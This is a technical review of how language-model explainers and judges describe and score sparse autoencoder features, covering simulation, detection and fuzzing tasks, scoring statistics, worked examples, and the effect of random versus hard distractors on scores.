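# Distractors, judge models and bias in automated interpretability scores

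## How an explanation of a feature is written and scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe the internal parts of another language model in plain words. One model, the explainer, reads passages of text that activate one of these parts and writes a sentence about what the passages have in common. A second model, the judge, is given that sentence and some new text, and predicts where the part becomes active. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the sentence's score.

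Researchers want such descriptions because a model's outputs alone may not reveal, for example, whether it relies on a biased rule of thumb. They also use the scores to compare methods of taking a model apart, and count it in a method's favour if its parts get better-scoring explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) states that this pipeline underlies most interpretability evaluations of sparse autoencoders, the tool that supplies most of the parts now under study.

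### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, that it revises layer by layer. The most obvious unit to study is the single neuron, which produces one number per token and "fires" when that number is well above zero. If a neuron fired only on French text, a reader could label it "French text".

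Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each one fires in several unrelated contexts, so no short label fits. A common hypothesis is that this happens because of superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a direction, a particular weighted mix of many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. The version in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, takes a vector of activations $x$, computes a list of coefficients $c$ from it, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions $f_i$:

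$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Training adjusts the matrix $M$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. After training, each direction $f_i$ is a feature, the coefficient $c_i$ is that feature's activation on the current token, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Some papers call a feature a "latent". Other designs achieve sparsity differently. For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token.

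Training produces a great many directions, all without names. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and they cite one from Anthropic with 34 million, of which 12 million ever fired. A person who spent one minute on each feature of the GPT-4 dictionary would need about 130 years of full-time work, so the reading has to be shared among many people or automated.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

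The method predates these large dictionaries. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed it at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and scored them. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all, and that the method used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest single-token activations.

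OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. One suspected cause was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated contexts that no short sentence can cover.

Later in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues ran nearly the same procedure on the features of small SAEs. The features scored higher on average than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage was large in early layers and almost gone in the last one. Among the first five features in index order, an explanation about the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one about legal terms and court case references scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than no information.

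### The pipeline in order

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) described a later, much larger version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released it as an open-source library called delphi. Its steps are typical, though almost every number in them differs between studies.

The first step is to collect activations. Paulo and colleagues ran the studied model over 10 million tokens of web text, in batches of 256, and recorded where each feature fired. Rare features are already a problem at this step. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, about 15% of features per layer never fired in the sample, and about 30% fired 200 times or fewer.

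Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 activating examples, which are 32-token passages on which the feature fires. These examples can come from only the strongest activations or from the whole range, and the choice changes the kind of explanation the explainer writes.

The explainer then writes its sentence from a prompt that shows where the feature fires. OpenAI's original prompt put each token on its own line next to its activation. Lee and colleagues point out that this layout takes four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard for a person to follow. Later prompts keep the text whole and put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues also list the activation strength of each marked token after the passage, and ask for a short description of what the examples share. Their prompt includes a worked example in which three snippets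 have "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" in brackets, and the answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. They rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported once it predicts activation on unseen text, both with and without the feature. The next step of the pipeline therefore tests the explanation on activating examples that the explainer has not seen and on distractors, which are passages where the feature does not fire. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating examples, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 distractors.

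Finally, the judge reads the explanation and makes predictions on the test items, and a formula turns those predictions into a score. The three most common tasks for the judge in the literature are simulation, detection and fuzzing.

### Simulation

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the judge predicts an activation for every token. The prompt states that each neuron responds to one particular thing in a short document, that activations run from 0 to 10, and that most of them will be 0. It then gives a few solved examples, each with an explanation and a passage whose activations are filled in. The explanation being tested and the new passage come next, with the passage written one token per line and the word "unknown" in place of each activation.

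At every "unknown", the program reads the probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_{10}$ that the judge assigns to the numbers 0 to 10, rescales them to sum to one, and takes the average $\hat{a} = \sum_k k\,p_k$ as the prediction. The judge doesn't have to generate any text, so one call covers the whole passage. This method needs access to the judge's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 as the judge, although they used GPT-4 to write the explanations. The alternative, a separate prompt for each token, is far slower.

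The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations and the predicted ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it out as OpenAI's code computes it, pooled over all tokens $t$ of all test passages $s$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

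Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation, $\hat{a}_{st}$ is the prediction, and a bar marks an average over all tokens. The numerator grows when the predictions are above their average on the same tokens as the true values. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to each leaves $r$ unchanged, so the judge only has to get the relative pattern right.

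The correlation depends heavily on which passages are included. Most studies use a "top-and-random" mix. Cunningham and colleagues take five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in total, because a purely random sample of that size would probably contain strong activations for only the most common features. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, course notes on the OpenAI paper, that the paper's gold standard was a different test, which puts the predicted activations back into the model and measures how much the model's output changes. That test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation as a reasonable proxy.

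### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of computation. In July 2024 the open-source research group EleutherAI proposed two tasks that need less. Both treat an explanation as a classifier that should let a reader decide whether the feature fires on a given piece of text. Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, later gave a statistical reason for this approach. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation is the difference between firing and not firing. A prediction with only two values, zero and the feature's average strength when active, would capture most of that variation.

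Detection asks about whole passages. The prompt casts the judge as an "intelligent and meticulous linguistics researcher", states the explanation, and lists five passages in shuffled order. The judge returns a 1 for each passage that has the described property and a 0 for each that does not. In one of the solved examples from Paulo and colleagues, the explanation concerns American football positions, specifically the tight end. The five snippets mention, in turn, a tight end of the Patriots, month names in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end, advertising rules for videos, and two tackles and a guard. The model answer is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. (It is debatable why the tackles count and the defensive end does not, which says something about how loose the task can be.)

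Fuzzing tests an explanation against individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens in double angle brackets and has to say whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Under the prompt's rules, a passage is correct only if every marked token fits. With the same football explanation, a snippet with "tight end" in brackets gets a 1, and one with "defensive" and "to the" in brackets gets a 0.

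The name "fuzzing" covers two ways of producing the wrongly marked passages. EleutherAI's original version draws seven activating examples from each tenth of the activation range. It marks five of them correctly and in the other two marks tokens on which the feature does not fire. The number of false marks equals the average number of marks across all examples. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations, instead uses passages on which the feature does not fire at all and marks sampled positions in them, as Chen describes.

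EleutherAI estimates that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 by earlier methods. Prompt length accounts for much of the difference. According to Paulo and colleagues, scoring one feature on 100 passages takes about 17,000 input tokens by detection and 20,000 by fuzzing. Simulation takes 105,000 with the one-call trick and nearly 500,000 without it.

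Yes-or-no answers need a different statistic from correlation. The simplest is the share of items the judge gets right. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gives this formula for SAEBench, a benchmark that compares SAEs.

 That paper (2025) also notes that in SAEBench one model does both jobs: it drafts the description and then classifies the held-out passages.

The plain share misleads when the two kinds of item are unequal in number. EleutherAI's detection test has 50 activating examples and 20 distractors, so a judge that always answers yes is right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on the two groups:

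$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating items judged correctly}}{\text{all activating items}} + \frac{\text{distractors judged correctly}}{\text{all distractors}}\right)$$

The judge that always answers yes now gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and so, on average, does one that flips a coin.

Other studies, van der Ben and colleagues among them, report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen activating item ranks above a randomly chosen distractor. If $p_i$ is the judge's confidence that item $i$ fits the explanation, $i$ runs over the $n_+$ activating items and $j$ over the $n_-$ distractors, then

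$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_i \sum_j \left(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Chance is again 0.5. For a judge that gives only bare yes-or-no answers, AUROC and balanced accuracy come out equal. They part ways when the judge supplies degrees of confidence, which a program can read from the probabilities of the answers "1" and "0".

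### A worked example

Gao and colleagues cite a unit from the OpenAI work that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still scores high for this unit. A simplified version of the case can be scored by hand. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only directly after "don't", and the explainer has proposed "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. The test has six items of four words each, every word counts as one token, and the judge follows the explanation exactly.

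| Text | True activation on "stop" | Simulation: prediction on "stop" | Detection: verdict | Fuzzing: marked word | Fuzzing: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | 10 | 10 | yes | stop | yes |
| They don't stop talking | 8 | 10 | yes | stop | yes |
| We don't stop here | 6 | 10 | yes | stop | yes |
| The bus stop moved | 0 | 10 | yes | bus | no |
| She likes green tea | no "stop" | no "stop" | no | green | no |
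| Rain fell all night | no "stop" | no "stop" | no | night | no |

In simulation scoring, all other tokens have a true and a predicted activation of 0. The true activations sum to 24 over 24 tokens, so their mean is 1. The predicted activations sum to 40, so their mean is 5/3. The numerator of the correlation is 240 − 24 × 1 × 5/3 = 200. The denominator is the square root of the product of two sums of squares, 200 − 24 = 176 and 400 − 66.7 = 333.3, which is about 242. The score is 200/242, or about 0.83.

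In detection, the judge accepts all three activating items and rejects two of the three distractors, so balanced accuracy is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. AUROC on these yes-or-no verdicts is also 0.83. Suppose instead that the judge reports confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 for the activating items, and 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 for the distractors. The activating item then has the higher confidence in eight of the nine pairs of an activating item and a distractor, so AUROC rises to 0.89.

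The explanation gets a perfect 1.00 on fuzzing. The false mark in the fourth sentence happened to fall on "bus", which the judge correctly rejects. If it had fallen on "stop", the score would have been 0.83. The same explanation can therefore get different scores depending on the task and even on where the marks are placed.

The correct explanation, "'stop' after 'don't'", would score 0.98 in simulation and 1.00 in the other two tasks. The simulation score is below 1 only because the judge predicts 10 where the true values are 10, 8 and 6. The correct explanation scores differently from the broad one only because of the sentence about the bus stop. If a random sentence without the word "stop" replaced that sentence, both explanations would get identical scores on all three tasks.

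## What each scoring task and statistic rewards

On real features, an explanation can score near the top on one task and below chance on another. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations in five ways to measure how far the tasks agree. The features came from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, each with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B was the judge for simulation, detection and fuzzing.

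The other two scores, embedding and surprisal, need no verdict from a judge. Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the query and every passage into vectors, and the program ranks the passages by how close their vectors lie to the query's. The score is the AUROC of that ranking. Surprisal scoring uses a base model, which has learned only to predict text. For each passage $x$, the program compares the probability that the model assigns to it after the explanation $z$ with the probability after a dummy explanation $\tilde{z}$, "Various unrelated sentences":

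$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

A good explanation should raise this difference more for activating examples than for distractors, and AUROC again measures how well it separates the two.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between each pair of scores. This correlation compares only the order in which two scores rank the explanations, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation between the rankings.

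| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on individual tokens. Features fire rarely, so a judge does well in simulation mainly by finding the few active tokens, and fuzzing tests nearly the same skill. Detection, embedding and surprisal depend on whole passages, and they agree better with one another than with simulation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between simulation and EleutherAI's detection and fuzzing scores taken together, which is roughly consistent with these figures.

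Some of the disagreement comes from the judge. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama as the simulation judge on 100 features, simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and its correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. Most of the disagreement remained even with the stronger judge.

Typical scores also differ by task. In another of their comparisons, Llama's explanations had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing, 0.74 on detection and 0.29 on simulation. So a simulation score of 0.3 is ordinary, while a fuzzing score of 0.6 is poor.

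### Four explanations on which the tasks disagree

Paulo and colleagues looked at individual explanations to see where the differences come from. One feature in layer 8 has a fuzzing score of 0.90 but a detection score of 0.43, slightly below chance. Its explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and adds that the tone is often formal. This describes the right kind of token but is too vague about the context. The feature fires, for example, on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento". In fuzzing, the judge sees "is needed" in brackets and correctly accepts it as a linking verb. In detection there are no brackets, and nearly every English sentence contains such a verb. The judge rejected the Magento sentence and accepted one about preventing "larger issues down the road", on which the feature doesn't fire.

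Another feature in the same layer scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Its explanation is about web addresses that contain query parameters. Fuzzing is easy here because correctly marked tokens belong to a link and incorrectly marked ones most likely don't. In simulation, the judge must also predict which parts of the address activate the feature, but the explanation doesn't specify them.

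Embedding scores can be too low or too high. A feature in layer 24 fires on the word "plus", and its explanation mentions conjunctions and simple addition. The simulation judge finds the word easily, and the simulation score is 0.73. But the activating sentences are about construction costs, potato bread and a Wonder Woman comic, which are unlike the subject of the explanation, and the embedding score is 0.43. The explanation of a feature in layer 16 covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs of movement or progression. Most of its activating sentences mention motion, so the embedding score is 0.74, but the simulation score is 0.04. In one sentence, the simulation judge predicted activations on "waited" and on a "to" near the end, and missed the real one on "to close down".

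Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, compared passages with other passages instead of with an explanation, and they attribute similar errors to the embedding model's low sensitivity to the activating token. The model represents a passage as a whole, and an off-the-shelf model is unlikely to have learned that double angle brackets mark the activating token.

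These cases are a good reason to report detection and fuzzing scores side by side, as Paulo and colleagues recommend. If fuzzing is high and detection is low, the explanation probably describes the tokens but not their context. The opposite pattern suggests that the explanation identifies the right subject matter but the wrong tokens.

### Cost and agreement with people

The tasks also differ in price. The table lists Paulo and colleagues' cost estimates for 100 test passages per feature, converted to US cents. The last column gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings.

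| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.7 | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| Simulation, one call per passage | 3.6 | 31.5 | 0.60 |
| Simulation, token by token | 18.7 | 219.1 | not reported separately |
| Detection | 0.6 | 5.5 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not reported | not reported | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.05 (small embedding model) | not applicable | 0.32 |

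Comparing costs within a single column probably understates the advantage of the cheaper tasks. Claude and Llama give similar fuzzing and detection scores, but Claude does better at simulation. A researcher who wants good simulation scores may therefore need Claude, the more expensive judge, but can use Llama for fuzzing. Simulation with Claude costs at least 45 times as much as fuzzing with Llama.

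For the human ratings, people read an explanation beside a passage and chose one of four grades, from "not related to the text" up to a full description of the activating tokens. They rated 700 passages for 81 features, with at least five passages per feature. Fuzzing matches the human ratings best, but with only 81 features, its lead over simulation and detection could easily be due to chance. The top grade also refers to tokens, which may favour a token-level task. Chance and the wording of the top grade are less likely to explain the much lower figures for surprisal and embedding. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding mainly for quick rounds of improvement and for roughly separating good explanations from bad ones.

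### Which statistics fall when an explanation is wrong

A formula turns the judge's answers into a score, and some formulas give almost the same score when the explanation gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right explanation is "pet".

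Recall is the share of activating items that the explanation covers. It is 1 for "pet", but also for "animal", which covers all six pictures. Precision is the share of covered items that activate the neuron, and it is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of items that are both covered and activating, divided by the number that are covered, activating or both. Only "pet", the right explanation, has an IoU of 1. The IoU is 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

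Two sanity checks extend this idea to large datasets. Both start with correct labels marking which items contain the neuron's concept, then corrupt those labels, which should lower the score. The missing-labels test deletes each label with probability one half, to simulate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test labels random additional items until twice as many are labeled, to simulate an explanation that is too broad.

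Oikarinen and colleagues counted the share of neurons for which the score dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used real neurons from vision and language models, as well as simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A statistic passed if this share exceeded 90% on both tests with both kinds of neuron. Five of the 18 statistics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The table shows some of the results for real neurons.

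| Statistic | Score drops with missing labels | Score drops with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
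| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |

The statistics that studies normally use for simulation, detection and fuzzing are all among those that fail. Balanced accuracy, AUROC and top-and-random correlation often barely change when an explanation becomes too broad.

The main reason is that most features are rare. Suppose a feature fires on 100 passages out of 100,000, and an explanation covers those 100 plus another 100 on which the feature is silent. Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. A judge who follows it accepts all the activating passages and rejects 99,800 of the 99,900 others, so balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.999)/2 = 0.9995. The loss of 0.0005 is too small to count in the test. F1 combines precision and recall:

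$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of activating passages the judge accepts, $FP$ the number of other passages it accepts and $FN$ the number of activating passages it rejects. In the example, F1 is 200/300, or 0.67. The correlation between the yes-or-no verdicts and the feature's firing is about 0.71. Both would fall by roughly the same amount if the feature were ten times rarer.

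It would be a mistake to conclude that studies can simply switch to F1. The example counts every passage in the collection, whereas a typical detection test has 100 activating examples and 100 random distractors. Since the explanation wrongly covers only about one in a thousand of the silent passages, the expected number of false acceptances in such a test is 0.1, and F1 would be about 0.9995, no better than balanced accuracy. The two correlation rows in the table make the same point. Oikarinen and colleagues used one formula for both, but for the top-and-random version they took 25 inputs from the most strongly activating 0.2% and 25 at random. That was enough to turn a pass into a failure. (Correcting for the natural frequency afterwards wouldn't help much either, because 100 distractors are too few to measure an error rate of one in a thousand.)

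Balanced accuracy does fall when an explanation is grossly vague, dropping to 0.90 if the judge wrongly accepts a fifth of all distractors. It also did reasonably well in another experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues, on neurons whose concept is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with an explanation and measured how reliably the correct pairings scored highest, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation on a uniform sample reached 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80 and AUROC 0.77, while correlation on a top-and-random sample reached only 0.66. So balanced accuracy is nearly as good as F1 at telling a right explanation from wrong ones when most of the wrong ones concern something else entirely. It is weaker when the wrong explanation is a somewhat broader version of the right one.

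Top-and-random sampling also gives great weight to the strongest activations, which may affect the model's output less than their size suggests. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured the change in its accuracy and loss. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of the neuron's total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. The figures may well differ for SAE features, since those are exactly zero on most inputs. Chen shows that mixing strong and random passages also lets a judge get part of the simulation score just by identifying which passages are active, without locating any active token.

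Plain accuracy fails both sanity checks, but *SAEBench* (2025) uses it for its detection-style score. Each feature gets 14 test passages, of which ten are random, two contain the strongest activations and two come from a sample weighted by activation. The judge lists the passages it expects to activate the feature and, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, may also answer "None". A judge that always answers "None" scores 10/14, or 0.71, if the feature doesn't activate on any of the random passages.

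*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports an average score of about 0.86 for a dictionary from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. That amounts to 12 correct answers out of 14. A judge could get this score by missing two activating passages, half of the total, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75, or by finding all of them but wrongly accepting two random passages, which gives 0.90.

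### Bad descriptions and bad features

A low score from any of these methods has at least two possible causes. The explainer may have described a clear feature badly, or the feature may have no single meaning. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) try to tell these apart with four measures. GPT-4o mini did most of the writing and rating in their experiments.

Clarity tests whether the description is precise enough to produce new text that activates the feature. A language model writes passages from the description alone, and the program compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural text. The score is $|2 \cdot \mathrm{AUROC} - 1|$, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none.

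Responsiveness uses only natural text, taken from both the highest activations and lower in the range. A model rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the described concept. The program drops the ambiguous 1s and applies the same formula to the rest.

Purity uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations belong to the described concept alone. The program sorts the passages from the strongest activation to the weakest and computes the average precision:

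$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall when the top $j$ passages count as active. Suppose three of the passages express the concept, and they rank first, third and fifth. The precision at those positions is 1, 2/3 and 3/5, so purity is the average of the three, 0.76. If the three passages had ranked first, second and third, purity would be 1.

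Faithfulness measures a feature's effect on the model's output. The program strengthens, weakens or reverses the feature while the model writes, and a rater checks how often the concept appears. If $R_0$ is the share of outputs with the concept when the feature is off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any other setting, faithfulness is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, or 0 if no other setting gives a higher share than $R_0$. It resembles the intervention scoring of Paulo and colleagues, which also measures this effect.

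The pattern across the measures shows where the problem lies. One feature responds to the idiom of having something "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Clarity is low because a model writing about belts will rarely produce the idiom. Responsiveness and purity are high because the description is close to the real concept and, presumably, few other belts appear in the natural passages. The description is at fault, and a more exact one should fix the problem.

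For another feature, the description captures the main concept but purity is low, which Puri and colleagues read as a sign of polysemanticity. A third feature responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity. When a description is too broad, responsiveness and purity are both low.

However, low purity alone doesn't prove that the feature is at fault. Under the definition in *FADE*, a feature that responds to several unrelated things can still get a perfect purity score if the description lists them all. Puri and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B neurons whose published descriptions came from an explainer that other researchers had trained to do well in simulation. Many descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores were barely better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse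 on purity. When Puri and colleagues wrote new descriptions for the same neurons, purity and responsiveness rose considerably and clarity fell slightly. The neurons hadn't changed, so part of the low purity must have come from the old descriptions.

The sanity checks help explain why clarity needs other measures beside it. Clarity uses a reversed form of AUROC, which ranks passages by activation and labels them by concept. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed labels, this statistic dropped for only 52.8% of real neurons. A description that covers one of a feature's three meanings can therefore have a clarity close to 1, because every passage written from it activates the feature. Purity uses the matching reversed form of AUPRC, which did much better, falling just short of 90% in one of the four tests. However, van der Ben and colleagues found that purity depends heavily on which passages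 are sampled.

Whether neurons or SAE features score higher depends on the measure. Among 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, neurons had higher average clarity (0.67 versus 0.57), while SAE features had higher average purity (0.69 versus 0.61). SAE features seem to be more specific and therefore harder to describe precisely. One cluster of SAE features had low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, as in the "belt" case.

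Scores fell with dictionary size in one study and rose in another, so neither alone can show whether larger dictionaries are generally easier to explain. When Puri and colleagues went from a dictionary of 16,000 features to one of 65,000, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, responsiveness from 0.78 to 0.71 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. When Paulo and colleagues went from 16,000 features to 131,000 on Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing scores rose from 0.73 to 0.76 and detection scores from 0.70 to 0.74. The two studies used different models, explainers and dictionary sizes, so the measures may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

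The most direct way to keep a feature's explanation from affecting its score is to test the feature without one, as the intruder task of Paulo and Belrose does. The judge sees five passages with marked tokens, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't, so guessing gives 20%. On 56 features from a small language model, people were right 65% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85. That is well above the 0.69 for fuzzing, but the comparison is tilted toward the intruder task, because here the people, who were the researchers themselves, did exactly the same task as the model. If a feature does well on this task and badly on detection, its explanation is probably the problem.

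## Random and hard distractors

An explanation that is too broad also describes some passages on which the feature doesn't fire, but it loses points only if the test includes such passages. Most studies draw distractors at random from ordinary text, where these passages are usually very rare.

The standard example is the "don't stop" neuron described earlier, which also fires at the end of "can't stop". Leo Gao found it and was the first to notice that explanations were too broad, according to the contributions list of Bills and colleagues. A year later, Gao and colleagues used it to show that many features have a quickly recognisable pattern in their activating examples, but the same pattern may also occur in plenty of text on which they don't fire. An explanation based on that pattern has good recall but poor precision, and creates an "illusion" of interpretability. Gao and colleagues argue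 that OpenAI's score depends disproportionately on recall. EleutherAI uses nearly the same case, with "stop" after "don't" or "won't", to argue that an explanation needs precision as well as recall.

### The "don't stop" neuron in numbers

Suppose the neuron fires in one in every 10,000 contexts, and 20 in every 10,000 contain the word "stop". The explainer proposes "the word 'stop'", and the judge applies this explanation exactly.

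The judge accepts the one activating context and 19 of the 9,999 others (0.19%), so balanced accuracy over all the text is (1 + 0.9981)/2 = 0.999. A typical test has only about 100 distractors. The chance that none of them contains "stop" is 0.9981^100, or about 83%, and in that case the explanation scores a perfect 1.0.

If every distractor instead contains "stop", the judge accepts them all, and balanced accuracy falls to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is chance. On natural text, a judge that relied on the explanation would be right in one of the 20 contexts it accepts, a precision of 5%.

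The table adds the correct explanation and a useless one for comparison.

| Explanation | Balanced accuracy, random distractors | Balanced accuracy, all distractors contain "stop" | Precision on natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "any English text" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| "the word 'stop'" | 0.999 | 0.5 | 5% |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

Random distractors separate the useless explanation from the broad one but barely separate the broad one from the correct one. Distractors that contain "stop" do the reverse, so a study needs both kinds to rank the three explanations correctly.

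Even hard distractors can't show that an explanation is too narrow. Suppose the explainer had proposed "'stop' after 'don't'", but a quarter of the activating contexts had "can't" instead of "don't". The judge would correctly reject every distractor but miss that quarter, so balanced accuracy would be (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875 with random or hard distractors.

### Precision and base rates

Balanced accuracy and precision can differ so much because only precision depends on how rare the feature is. Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts in which the feature fires, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of the other contexts that the judge wrongly accepts. Then

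$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}, \qquad \mathrm{BA} = \frac{r + (1 - f)}{2}$$

The base rate $\pi$ doesn't appear in the formula for balanced accuracy. With $\pi$ = 0.0001 and perfect recall, precision reaches 50% only if $f$ is also about 0.0001, or one false acceptance per 10,000 distractors.

One hundred random distractors are too few to measure such a small false-acceptance rate $f$. Even if $f$ were 3%, the judge would have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 100, so a perfect result rules out only rates above roughly 3%. At that rate, precision would be 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.03), meaning about one in 300 acceptances would be correct.

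Adding more random distractors helps slowly. A test would need almost 1,600 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one "stop" context, which is about 270,000 input tokens per feature at the rate Paulo and colleagues give for detection.

Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become sparser and more specific. According to the formula, if the neuron fired in only one context in 100,000 while "stop" stayed as common as before, the broad explanation's precision would fall from 5% to 0.5%, but its balanced accuracy on random distractors would still be 0.999.

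Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to measure precision directly with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), an older method that writes explanations as short token patterns rather than English sentences. N2G takes up to 16 passages that activate the feature and finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it. It then replaces one token at a time with padding, and if the feature still activates, that token becomes a wildcard. It also adds padding at the start to check whether the feature depends on position in the text. Gao and colleagues used another 16 activations to measure recall.

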